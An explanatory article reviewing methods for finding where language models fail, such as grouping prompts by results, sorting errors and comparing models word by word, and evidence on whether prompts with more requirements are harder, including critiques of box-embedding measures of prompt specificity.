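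Grouping prompts by how models perform on them can represent prompts that are hard because they require several skills at once, which methods that score each skill separately miss. In one puzzle about people trading books, a model has to follow the order of events and keep track of who holds each book. Models that had mastered both skills passed 74% of the time, models with only one passed 33% or 22%, depending on the skill, and models with neither passed 10%.

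Each of the 100 abilities also ranked the models almost the same way when Arda and colleagues retrained SkillEval, with an average correlation of 0.96. For a competing method with unnamed abilities, the average correlation was at most 0.43, even after the team rotated the results to match as closely as possible.

But stable abilities can still be redundant. Arda and colleagues tested whether a model's estimated ability on a skill predicted its accuracy on new questions requiring that skill, after accounting for the model's overall accuracy. The correlation was 0.35, and it was still 0.22 when they randomly reassigned questions to skills within each benchmark. The 0.35 correlation fell to 0.021 after they accounted for accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 existing subtasks. A developer whose benchmark already has good categories may learn little more from the 100 skills.

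SkillEval also failed to transfer to IFEval, the benchmark that comes closest to testing specificity. With IFEval and one other benchmark left out of training, the models SkillEval chose for IFEval's questions were right 41.0% of the time, slightly less than the 43.7% from choosing models at random. Always using the strongest model gave 73.1%. Some of IFEval's skills never appeared in the remaining training data, but most of its questions did not involve those skills. Results on mathematics, science and logic puzzles evidently did not predict well which models follow detailed instructions.

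### Letting results choose between rules

Results have more influence in TIDE (Tree-Induced Diagnostic Evaluation) than in SkillEval, where they can't change a group once the skills are fixed. In TIDE, a language model proposes several ways of dividing the prompts, each described in words, and Chen and colleagues use the results to choose one.

At each step, GPT-5.2 reads the prompts and reference answers, but not the tested models' results, and proposes ten rules, each dividing the prompts into two to five groups. Its instructions suggest dividing prompts by subject or type of ability, but also by complexity, including the number of constraints, and by whether the constraints are few and loose or many and interlocking. GPT-5.2 then assigns every prompt to a group under each rule. TIDE scores the ten divisions, keeps the best, and repeats the process within each group.

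The score depends mainly on variance. If a model passes a share p of the prompts in a group, the variance of its results is p(1 − p). This is zero when the model passes every prompt or none, and at its highest, 0.25, when it passes half. The gain from a division is

gain = variance before − average variance within the groups afterwards,

where larger groups count for more in the average.

Suppose a model passes 20 general prompts and fails 20 specific ones. It passes half overall, so the variance is 0.25.

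| Way of dividing the 40 prompts | Passes in first group | Passes in second group | Variance left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By specificity | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| By an unrelated subject | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| By a subject partly related to specificity | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.2275 | 0.0225 |

Dividing the prompts by specificity removes all the variance, and dividing them by an unrelated subject removes none. The gain from any division into two groups is w₁w₂(p₁ − p₂)², where w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the prompts and p₁ and p₂ are their pass rates. Halving the difference in pass rates therefore cuts the gain to a quarter.

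The same formula avoids the earlier false alarm about travel planning, where a model passed 50 of 100 travel prompts and 80 of 100 poetry prompts. Dividing the 200 prompts by topic gives a gain of 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225. Dividing them by specificity gives pass rates of 90% and 40%, and a gain of 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625, so TIDE would divide them by specificity. Within each of those groups, travel and poetry have the same pass rate, so dividing further by topic would give no gain.

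The hidden weakness in recipes is harder to find because only 10 of the 100 recipe prompts were specific, and by default TIDE rejects any division that leaves a group with fewer than 100 prompts. A developer would need about 1,000 recipe prompts before TIDE could separate the specific ones. TIDE also penalizes uneven divisions by multiplying the gain by the smallest group's size as a fraction of an equal share. When Chen and colleagues removed this penalty, the ranking of weak groups became much less stable.

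With several models, TIDE averages the variance across them and gives equal weight to how far apart the models' pass rates are. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of story and Python prompts. Model X passes every story prompt and fails every Python prompt, and model Y does the opposite. Both models pass half the prompts overall, but within each subject one model passes every prompt and the other passes none, so dividing by subject gets a high score.

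TIDE only partly distinguishes the weaknesses of particular models from prompts that are hard for every model, though Chen and colleagues present it as a way to do so. If every model fails every prompt in a group, no variance is left and TIDE won't divide the group further. But when a collection mixes prompts that every model passes with prompts that every model fails, separating the two removes a great deal of variance. TIDE will therefore often divide prompts by difficulty, as FailureScope probably does. Unlike FailureScope's groups, each of TIDE's comes with a rule that a developer can read and test.

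In a published tree for reasoning puzzles, TIDE first divided the prompts by the form of the answer. It then divided the multiple-choice questions by how many people or objects the model has to keep track of: two or three, four or five, or more than five. The rule for the last group also mentions many interdependent constraints, so this division is close to a division by specificity. But questions that name four films and ask which of four others is most similar appear in all three groups, so GPT-5.2 seems to have applied the rule inconsistently. A developer should read some prompts from each group before trusting the group's description.

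The choice of rule matters. Accuracy in the weak groups was 13.59 points below the model's overall accuracy when Chen and colleagues used results to choose among the proposals, but 1.53 points below when they chose at random from the same proposals. They also report that TIDE's groups generalize better to new prompts than those of EvalTree and SkillVerse.

TIDE can reveal large changes behind a nearly constant average. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by 0.7 points on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, but GPT-5.4 was 41.2 points worse on questions involving large numbers. Smaller differences need more caution. On contract law, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 88.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8%. Those percentages could come from 88 and 77 correct answers out of 99, or from 8 and 7 out of 9.

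All of these experiments used questions that a program can mark as right or wrong. Open-ended requests, where differences in specificity probably matter most, remain untested.

### Sorting the errors

A wrong answer often contains information beyond the fact that it is wrong. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) groups the errors themselves. A language model reads the prompt, the wrong answer, any reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against that list, and writes a short label for the first major error. The method then merges the labels into broader categories.

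Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and arrived at 17 categories. Errors of logic were the most common. The second most common was "Missing Required Element", where the answer left out something the prompt asked for. When the researchers read examples, they found answers that ignored constraints or dealt with only part of the question. They consider this error common but neglected.

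This is useful evidence for a developer who suspects that specificity is the problem. If a model fails the 500-word romance between the rival bakers, ErrorMap might report that the story has no ferry or that the plot makes no sense. A cluster score does not distinguish between these two causes.

Grouping prompts by how models perform on them can also correct a wrong assumption about what a benchmark measures. On three benchmarks meant to test difficult reasoning or knowledge, about 44% of the errors, including miscalculations, miscounts and missing elements, had little to do with reasoning.

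However, ErrorMap analyzes only failures, so it can't show how often a model includes what a prompt requires. A long, specific prompt also gives a model more to leave out. A high count of missing elements could therefore come from a model that often omits things or from prompts that require many things. The developer would still need to compare failure rates at each level of specificity.

The labels seem fairly accurate. In one check, a second language model chose between the assigned category and a random one, and it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. This is an easy test, because a random category is often obviously wrong.

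### Comparing two models word by word

BehaviorBox, by Tjuatja and Neubig, applies a similar idea to single words. It compares how well two language models predict each word in existing text, such as books, web pages and code, so nobody has to grade answers.

Each word gets a list of 770 numbers. The first 768 are an embedding of the word in its context, and the last two are the probabilities that the two models gave it. Those two would otherwise have little effect, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up until they make up 70% of the list's overall size. A sparse autoencoder, which is a type of neural network, learns 3,000 recurring patterns and represents each list as a combination of a few of them. The researchers keep the patterns where the two models' predictions clearly differ, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet names the words that fit each pattern best.

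The resulting groups can be very narrow, such as the word "were" in phrases like "if you were". They can also show where a model that is worse overall does better. Llama 2 7B predicted text better overall than the version trained for chat, but the chat version did better in 17 of the 26 groups that BehaviorBox found. Many of those involved storytelling style, web content or common phrases.

Some of the differences also show up when the models write freely. Tjuatja and Neubig predicted that one of two models would use certain words or symbols more often, and six of their eight predictions were statistically significant. But BehaviorBox is of limited use for studying specificity because it measures how well models predict existing text, not whether their answers meet the requirements of a request.

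### What these methods cost

Clustering signatures requires results from many models on the same prompts. A complete table for FailureScope would have 18 × 2,664 = 47,952 graded answers, and SkillEval uses about 36 million. Public archives hold such results for well-known benchmarks, but a company with its own prompts would have to run all the models and grade their answers itself. Using fewer models makes the signatures cruder. For example, two models can produce only four signatures.

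Signatures can also be unreliable if models give different answers on different attempts. Suppose each of 18 models has an 80% chance of passing a certain prompt. If a developer tests the prompt twice, each model has a 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% chance of getting different results, so the two signatures will differ for about six of the 18 models on average. Repeated attempts would reduce this noise but take several times as much compute.

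Once the results exist, adding a new model can take relatively few questions. Arda and colleagues found that 20 questions, each chosen based on the previous answers, predicted a new model's benchmark scores about as well as 100 random questions. They prefer questions that involve several skills and that the model seems about equally likely to get right or wrong.

TIDE can work with a single model's results, but it needs many calls to another model to sort the prompts. Testing ten rules on 1,500 prompts takes 15,000 classifications for the first division alone, but developers can reuse the finished tree for other models. ErrorMap takes about as much computation as the original evaluation, because it analyses every failed answer separately.

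Groups based on results can also be hard to label. In a check on the earlier, 15-cluster version of FailureScope, a second language model judged that only 54.7% of sampled tasks fitted their cluster's label. The figure was 93.3% for arithmetic clusters but 30% for the parts of one very large cluster. A label that fits so few tasks is of little use to a data team. Tjuatja and Neubig discard groups with no coherent description, which keeps the report readable but may hide real differences between models.

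TIDE avoids unnamed groups because every division starts as a rule in words. Its rules also let a developer place a new prompt before any model has answered it, which isn't possible with a signature. But TIDE can find only divisions that a language model proposes. If none of the ten rules concerns specificity, TIDE may choose a topic related to it, and the developer will again blame the topic.

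## Whether more specific prompts are harder

Separating general prompts from specific ones helps a developer only if models do worse on the specific ones. Bhuiya and colleagues expect this because specific prompts have fewer valid answers, but that doesn't always make a prompt harder to answer correctly.

Suppose one prompt asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and a second asks for the same proof but requires it to start by multiplying a finite list of primes together and adding 1. Fewer answers satisfy the second prompt, and all of them also satisfy the first, but the second is probably easier because it reveals the main idea of the proof. Only experiments can show how often extra requirements make a prompt harder or easier.

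### The arithmetic of several requirements

If a model meets each requirement with a fixed probability, and failing one makes it no more or less likely to fail another, then

P(all n requirements met) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

A model that meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time meets all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% each, it meets all ten 90% of the time, and at 90% each, only 35%.

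This decline appears only if an answer must meet every requirement to pass. If the grader instead awarded the share of requirements met, the first model would average 95% whether the prompts had one requirement or ten. The same answers can therefore show a gap of 35 points between general and specific prompts, or no gap, depending on the grading rule.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If each of ten requirements fails 5% of the time, the model would meet all ten in 95% of answers if the failures always occurred together, but in only 50% if they never did. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of requirements. It averaged 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always fail together. Correlations were higher mainly when both requirements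 depended on the same feature of the answer. For example, writing a set number of sentences and making their first letters spell a word had a correlation of 0.50, because an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

Other requirements make each other easier or harder to meet. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models business-writing tasks with up to 20 requirements and found pairs of both kinds.

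A bigger problem is that a requirement can become harder to meet when others are present. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested this on six models from 2024. They measured how often each model followed each instruction when given alone, then multiplied those rates to predict how often it would follow ten at once. The predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average. When they multiplied rates measured with nine other instructions present, the error was 2 points. Treating the instructions as independent therefore worked well, but only with the lower rates that models achieve when following each instruction alongside others. In a coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept within a limit on line length 99% and 97% of the time when it was the only style rule, but 20% and 2% of the time when there were five others.

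The formula also fails for averages over different models. On prompts with eight requirements, Vasileva's 15 models met 41% of the individual requirements. By the formula, less than 0.1% of answers (0.41⁸) should have met all eight, but 5.7% did. If half the models met each requirement 80% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, the average would still be 41%, but about 8% of answers would meet all eight, nearly all of them from the better models.

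### Experiments that add requirements

*FollowBench*, the 2024 benchmark that Bhuiya and colleagues used to test their encoder, adds requirements to a prompt one at a time, up to five. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that almost all of its 13 models did worse at the fifth level than at the first. Harada and colleagues criticize the part of FollowBench that mixes different kinds of requirement, because it has only 17 prompts per level and models sometimes score better at a higher level than at a lower one. FollowBench also uses a language model as a judge, which can hide part of a decline. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to prompts with ten instructions, it accepted 65.7% as fully compliant, while a program found that only 21.3% were.

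In *CS4*, Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) used many more requirements, up to 39 for a single story. They wanted to measure creativity, and they give a different reason to expect a decline. A model can answer a general request with something close to a good story from its training data, but not once the requirements rule out the stories it has seen. GPT-4 extracted some of the requirements from stories written by people, which guarantees that at least one valid answer exists.

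In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When 500 words were required, the best model included only 68% of them. According to Kutomanov, some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a threshold and then declined quickly, while other models declined steadily or dropped off early.

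The 68% is now out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, a company that sells monitoring software. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro began leaving words out at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words.

Other kinds of requirement remain difficult. Vasileva combined 1 to 12 requirements from a pool of 36, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or putting sentences in order of length. Programs checked every answer. GPT-5.5 did best, but its rate of meeting all the requirements fell below 50% when there were seven. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below 50% with three or fewer requirements.

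*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the user adds requirements over several turns. In one part, programs check one to three format requirements, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. The other part has up to 20 requirements about meaning or style, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide, and language models judge most of these.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models write a document from an outline and are scored on the weighted share of requirements they meet. Most requirements apply to a single section. The number of requirements per section grows while the topics and outlines stay the same, so a change in subject can't explain a lower score.

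| Test | Number of requirements | Success means | Score with fewest | Score with most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva, 15 models | 1 to 8 | all met | 70.7% | 5.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, format | 1 to 3 | all met | 33.4% | 12.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, meaning and style | 1–3 to 15–20 | all met | 75.7% | 28.3% |
| Goldstein and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | few to numerous per section | weighted share | 95% | 92% |
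| Goldstein and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 | few to numerous per section | weighted share | 92% | 81% |
| Goldstein and colleagues, GPT-5 nano | few to numerous per section | weighted share | 71% | 47% |

The last three rows cover short outlines, on which the eight stronger models that Goldstein and colleagues highlight lost between 3 and 12 points. Even with losses this small, a strong model can still often miss at least one requirement in a document. If a model meets each requirement 92% of the time and failures are independent, only about 19% of documents with 20 requirements will satisfy all of them.

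Full compliance quickly becomes rare as a prompt adds rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on prompts with between 10 and 160 rules. With 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed all of them. A model that met each rule 99% of the time, with independent failures, would have followed all 80 about 45% of the time.

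Experiments have given conflicting results on whether individual requirements get harder as others are added. Vasileva found that each extra requirement cut the average success rate on individual requirements to 92.2% of its previous value. Goldstein and colleagues found that adding requirements to other parts of a document lowered a section's score even when the section's own number of requirements stayed the same. The loss was 5.5% per step for GPT-5 nano and 1.5% for GPT-5.5. Xu and colleagues found no such effect. The success rate on individual format requirements stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%.

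Xu and colleagues' task selection may explain the difference. They kept a task only if a strong model met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. This probably removed more of the difficult combinations from the tasks with three requirements, leaving combinations that were easier than average. They balanced the kinds of requirement afterwards, but the same kind can be easy for one topic and hard for another. On balance, the evidence favours some effect from the number of requirements, at least for weaker models.

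Models in these experiments sometimes failed for reasons other than an inability to handle several requirements. Some of Vasileva's models used up their output limit on reasoning before they finished the answer. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth place to second. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the format tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%. A developer who finds that a model fails specific prompts should therefore try a larger output limit or more reasoning before collecting training data.

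### Why a count is not enough

Measuring specificity by the number of requirements treats them all equally, but some are far harder than others. In tests by Xu and colleagues, models met 90.6% of the individual requirements about meaning and style but only 37.5% of the format requirements. As a result, they passed 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20 meaning and style requirements but only 20.5% of tasks with two format requirements. Lenient judging of meaning and style may account for part of this difference, since programs checked the format requirements. Still, a developer who sorted these tasks by number of requirements would put many of them in the wrong order of difficulty.

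Combining requirements also lowers models' success on some requirements more than on others. In Vasileva's tests, models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only requirement and 90% of the time across all the tests. They managed an acrostic 99% of the time by itself but only 50% across all the tests. Vasileva suggests that success drops most on requirements a model has to keep track of throughout its answer. This may help explain why GPT-5.5 could include thousands of words in Arize's test but struggled with seven of Vasileva's requirements. The scoring also differs. An answer that includes 99% of 5,000 words leaves out 50, so it would fail a test that required all of them.

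Difficulty also depends on how much of the answer each requirement covers. Goldstein and colleagues wrote some prompts without an outline, so that every requirement applied to the whole document. These prompts had about a tenth as many requirements as the prompts with outlines, but GPT-5.5 averaged 71% on them, compared with 96% on the others. "Write section 2 in French" and "Write everything in French" each add one requirement, but they may differ greatly in difficulty when combined with other requirements.

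### Scores plotted against box volume

Bhuiya and colleagues looked for the same decline in unmodified prompts. They measured each prompt's specificity by the volume of its box, which should be smaller for a more specific prompt, and compared this measure with prompt length. The prompts and scored answers came from UltraFeedback, a collection used to train chatbots, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations. For LMSYS, the scores came from a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer.

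For each tested model, they plotted the scores against the logarithm of box volume and smoothed them into a curve by averaging over nearby points. They then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with the formula

f(x) = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) + b.

Here x is the logarithm of the volume, b is the lower plateau, L is the height of the rise above it, x₀ is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. A sigmoid suits the data because scores often level off for very general and very specific prompts. The researchers measured the typical distance between the smoothed scores and the sigmoid, then repeated the procedure with the logarithm of prompt length.

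On UltraFeedback, the error was on average 45.3% lower with volume than with length across 16 models. The reduction ranged from 20.2% for GPT-4 to 72.2% for WizardLM 13B. On LMSYS, the average reduction was 18.3%, and length gave the better fit for 3 of the 16 models: Dolly v2 12B, Claude 1 and Vicuna 7B.

The UltraFeedback calculation shows how smoothly average scores follow volume. It never compares volume with a known level of specificity, so it doesn't support the abstract's description of the result as a 45% reduction in error "in predicting specificity".

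A smooth curve can also be nearly flat. If a developer gave each prompt a random number, the smoothed scores would barely change, and a sigmoid with L close to zero would fit them well. Bhuiya and colleagues also report that the sloping part of the sigmoid, where scores still change with volume, covers a much wider range than it does for length. A nearly flat curve could do well on this measure too, if its slight slope extended across the whole range. The height L would more directly measure how much a model's score depends on specificity.

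Smoothing also averages out the differences between prompts with similar volumes. Individual prompts can therefore vary widely even when the fit is good, and volume could still be a poor guide to whether a model will fail a particular one. Prompts with small boxes may differ from the others in subject, which these curves don't account for.

Most of the models date from 2023, including Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the smallest errors on UltraFeedback with both volume and length, possibly because their scores varied less. Goldstein and colleagues found much smaller losses for strong recent models than for a weak one, so the slopes may well be gentler for current models than in the 2023 data.

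### Detail that supplies missing information

When researchers add requirements to a prompt, they usually grade the answer on the stated requirements. In other tests, the grader also enforces requirements that the prompt leaves out, so adding detail to the prompt can make it easier.

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, studied how much detail a model needs in a prompt to solve a programming problem reliably, and how much further detail improves its results. They started with a minimal description of each problem and added detail until they reached the full original prompt. At each level, they measured how often Qwen and Llama models wrote a correct program on the first attempt. On their version of HumanEval, accuracy fell slightly once prompts exceeded 200 words, perhaps because the extra text was redundant or confusing.

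Suppose a prompt asks for a function that sorts a list of names, and the tests expect it to ignore capital letters. Let G be the set of programs that pass the tests. Some programs satisfy the prompt but fail the tests, so V(A) is larger than G. If the developer adds "ignore capital letters", V(A) shrinks towards G, but G stays the same. The model is now more likely to pass because it no longer has to guess how to treat capital letters. If there were four equally plausible ways to order the names and the model chose one at random, it would pass 25% of the time without the extra instruction and perhaps nearly always with it.

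Now suppose the developer adds "use no more than ten lines" and a new test to enforce it. This time G shrinks as well, and the task probably becomes harder. An encoder that takes only the prompts as input can't distinguish the two cases. PROMPT2BOX should give the more detailed prompt a smaller box in both cases, although the model's pass rate may rise in one and fall in the other.

Bhuiya and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding under-specified prompts from their argument. They mention research on such prompts by Zi, Menon and Guha, and Kim's *Detail Matters* (2025), which examines how prompt specificity affects reasoning. The exclusion is reasonable for defining specificity, but a developer working with production logs can't easily apply it. Many users send a short request and are disappointed because the answer lacks something they never mentioned. These prompts would have large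 boxes and low scores, the opposite of the expected pattern. Training on prompts with many requirements would barely improve those scores, but teaching the model to ask a clarifying question might help.

*An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) varied the specificity of system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) and found that more specific prompts did not consistently improve the generated code. They consistently improved Java programs, but only when the prompt also contained relevant examples.

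### Short prompts can be very hard

Difficulty can also come from the problem itself. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A request to prove it fits in one sentence, yet the theorem went unproved for more than 350 years. A request for a birthday poem with a dozen requirements about names, hobbies and rhymes is far easier to fulfill.

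If everything that makes an answer hard to find counts as a requirement, then more specific prompts are harder by definition, and the claim that they are harder can't be tested. The definition of specificity includes implied requirements, so one could argue that a request for a proof has many, because every step must follow from the ones before it. It is more useful to ask whether adding a requirement makes a prompt harder when everything else stays the same. Specificity is then one source of difficulty, alongside the knowledge and reasoning needed to answer the prompt.

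Prompt length has similar problems as a measure of specificity. "Write a sestina" is three words but calls for 39 lines and a fixed pattern of repeated end words. "Write me a poem about anything you like, in whatever style you feel like using today" is much longer and requires little more than a poem. A prompt can also be long because the user has pasted in an article to summarise.

Length still works fairly well on average as a measure of specificity, since people usually need words to state requirements. Bhuiya and colleagues therefore treat it as a strong baseline, but they cite research on several kinds of text where other measures did better. One paper they cite, *When More Words Say Less* by Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), is about separating length from specificity in image descriptions. Length is easy to compute, so a developer might start with it, then check by hand for long prompts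 with few requirements and short prompts with many.

### Whether people agree on specificity

Ideally, a better measure of specificity than length would match human judgement, but in the human study by Bhuiya and colleagues, two of the four annotators agreed, on average, on only 45.3% of the 50 pairs. (The 45.3% reduction in error on UltraFeedback is unrelated.) The annotators' instructions gave a clear-cut example, in which a request for four descriptions of a painting with a mountain, a blue sky and a tree is more specific than a request for the three primary colours of light, but many of the real pairs were closer in specificity.

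At least three of the four annotators agreed on 52% of the pairs. On another 26%, two saw a difference in the same direction and two saw none. Bhuiya and colleagues count both cases as agreement, which gives 78%, but four people answering at random would reach 48% by the same method.

Annotators rarely contradicted each other directly. They split evenly over which prompt was more specific in only one pair, while random answers would have produced about four such pairs. People therefore seem to share a rough sense of specificity but disagree about whether a small difference counts. Researchers who add requirements to a fixed prompt avoid this problem, because the new version keeps all the old requirements. A developer who sorts unrelated prompts into general and specific groups still has this problem, and would do better to compare clearly general prompts with clearly specific ones and leave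 out those in between.

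## Whether ordinary embeddings already carry difficulty

According to Bhuiya and colleagues, ordinary embeddings can't locate the robot-story weakness "because of their lack of specificity information". Their formal argument supports a narrower claim. Like cosine similarity, any distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions, so it can't show which prompt is more specific. But a developer also has the embeddings themselves. Let f(a) be the embedding of prompt a, and suppose some list of weights w makes the weighted sum w · f(a) larger for more specific prompts. Then

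w · f(a) − w · f(b)

is positive when a is the more specific prompt and negative when b is. Symmetry doesn't rule out such weights. CSDelta, which reads specificity from a vector's length, already shows that vectors can hold the order of two prompts.

A clustering algorithm benefits little from this because it uses the distances between embeddings. The coordinates below are invented. Real embeddings have no coordinate reserved for specificity, though they may have a direction that represents it.

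| Prompt | Topic | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a romantic story | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Write a 500-word romance between rival bakers on a sinking ferry | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Plan a trip to Rome | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Plan three days in Rome for a vegetarian in a wheelchair with 200 euros | 11 | 1 | 4 |

The two romance prompts are about 1.4 apart, and the two general prompts are 10 apart. K-means with two clusters therefore groups the romances together and the trips together, and each cluster's average score is 6.5. Yet the formula 9 − 5 × specificity predicts all four scores exactly from the same coordinates.

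A direction's share of the average squared distance between prompts equals its share of the total variance. Here the variances are 25.25 for topic and 0.25 for specificity, so specificity contributes about 1%. If the developer multiplied the specificity coordinate by 20, K-means would separate general prompts from specific ones. But the developer would first have to find the right direction among several hundred, which requires prompts whose specificity or results are already known.

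### Predicting a score from five neighbours

Bhuiya and colleagues tested how well closeness between prompts predicts scores. For each of 17 models, they set aside 70% of the scored UltraFeedback prompts as a reference set and predicted the score on each remaining prompt by averaging the scores of its five nearest reference prompts. Like clustering, this method uses only closeness, so it is a good test of what a clustering algorithm could get from a representation. They measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores.

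| Representation | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.829 |
| Vectors, entailment treated as similarity | 1.606 |
| Vectors, no entailment data | 1.561 |
| Boxes, no entailment data | 1.561 |
| Boxes | 1.528 |
| Boxes, no linking examples | 1.478 |

The boxes' error is about 5% lower than that of the vectors in the second row, but only about 2% lower than that of the vectors trained without entailment data. The second-row vectors probably did worse than the other vectors because their training pulled general and specific versions of a prompt together.

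Even the 2% is uncertain, because two columns of per-model errors in the appendix to Bhuiya and colleagues' paper don't match their printed averages. The 17 figures under "Box" average 1.549, not the printed 1.528, which would cut the lead over the better vectors to 0.8%. The figures for boxes without entailment data average 1.528, not the printed 1.561. Swapped headings would explain the printed 1.528 but not the 1.561. If the headings are right, the entailment data made the boxes slightly worse at this test, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that boxes do better because their volume reflects difficulty.

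All the other columns match their averages, including the one for boxes without the linking examples. Those boxes beat the better vectors by about 5%, which is the best evidence here that boxes bring prompts with similar scores closer together. However, they also do worst of all the boxes at plain similarity.

All these representations leave most of the variation in scores unexplained. If the random baseline averages five randomly chosen prompts, its error should be √1.2 times the standard deviation of the scores, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.67. Always predicting the average score would give that same error. Compared with this constant prediction, the better vectors reduce the squared error by about 13%, the boxes by 14% to 16%, and the boxes without linking examples by 22%. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the scores, which no representation could predict.

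### Training a predictor to read difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested whether a problem's difficulty can be predicted from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute while processing a prompt. For each of 60 models, they trained a weighted sum of those numbers to predict difficulty. On problems kept out of training, the best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings derived from human results for AMC, a set of American mathematics contests, and 0.81 for Codeforces programming problems. For GSM8K school arithmetic problems, whose difficulty ratings came from language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

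These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best from many layers, positions and models. The top scores also came from models with around 70 billion parameters, far larger than the networks developers normally use to embed prompts. The experiment therefore shows that a vector computed from a prompt can encode difficulty along a single direction, but not how much information about difficulty an ordinary prompt embedding contains.

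Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, included an ordinary embedding model in their comparison. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 3,811 to 5,000 language models, using one-parameter item response theory. They then compared several ways of predicting the difficulty of new questions:

- **Frozen embeddings.** The network stays unchanged, and the team trains only a weighted sum of its output. Qwen3-Embedding is an ordinary embedding model, while Gemma 3 is a language model whose final hidden state serves as the embedding.
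- **Fine-tuning.** Training adjusts the whole of RoBERTa, a small text-reading network.
- **Prompting.** A large model sees ten questions with their difficulties and estimates the next one.
- **Written hypotheses.** Gemini 3.1 Pro compares easy and hard questions and proposes properties that might explain the difference. Another model marks which properties each question has, and a regression turns the marks into a prediction.

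The table gives R², the fraction by which the predictions reduce squared error compared with always guessing the average. A negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

| Predictor | GSM8K | BBH puzzles | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding, frozen | 0.200 | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 3 4B, frozen | 0.191 | 0.554 | −0.019 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.362 | 0.646 | −0.038 |
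| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.346 | 0.139 | −0.134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| Written hypotheses | 0.373 | 0.580 | 0.090 |

On GSM8K, the ordinary embedding clearly carries some information about difficulty, but RoBERTa's result shows that the text contains much more. The embedding may also hold more than 0.200 suggests. It has more dimensions than there were training questions (roughly 1,100), so the regression could easily have missed a weak direction.

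Topic probably explains much of the high figures for the BBH puzzles. The puzzles come from six subtasks, including versions of one task with three, five and seven objects to put in order. An embedding that only recognised the subtask would predict difficulty fairly well. Puzzles that involve ordering at least five objects make up 24% of the test set and are 1.43 units harder than the rest, and this difference alone accounts for about a quarter of the variance in difficulty. When difficulty follows topic this closely, ordinary clustering can also separate harder puzzles from easier ones.

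The embeddings predicted none of the difficulty on Winogrande, where the task is to identify which of two people or things a sentence refers to. People can do better. When annotators judged which of two questions was harder, they agreed with the measured difficulty 73.4% of the time, which Cui and colleagues convert to an R² of about 0.45. They call this a ceiling, but it measures human performance, and a better predictor might exceed it.

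Adding the written hypotheses to the frozen embeddings raised R² by 0.18 to 0.19 on GSM8K and by about 0.05 on the BBH puzzles. Even the fine-tuned RoBERTa improved on GSM8K, from 0.362 to 0.468. The most useful properties mostly concern what the solver has to do. For example, GSM8K questions in which intermediate results feed later calculations were about 1.5 units harder than the others. The model that marked the properties also saw the reference answer, which may have made the number of steps easier to judge. One property was that the reference answer was wrong, which applied to 1% of the questions and made them 3.7 units harder.

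### Small edits that change difficulty

A property can predict difficulty without causing it, so Cui and colleagues edited questions to add or remove properties. In one GSM8K problem, the solver works out the total cost of a shopper's shorts, trousers and shoes. The harder version adds shirts to test the hypothesis that tracking four or more kinds of thing makes a question harder. The easier version of another problem reduces four dogs to three. Two language models solved each edited question from scratch and checked that the edit had changed the intended property.

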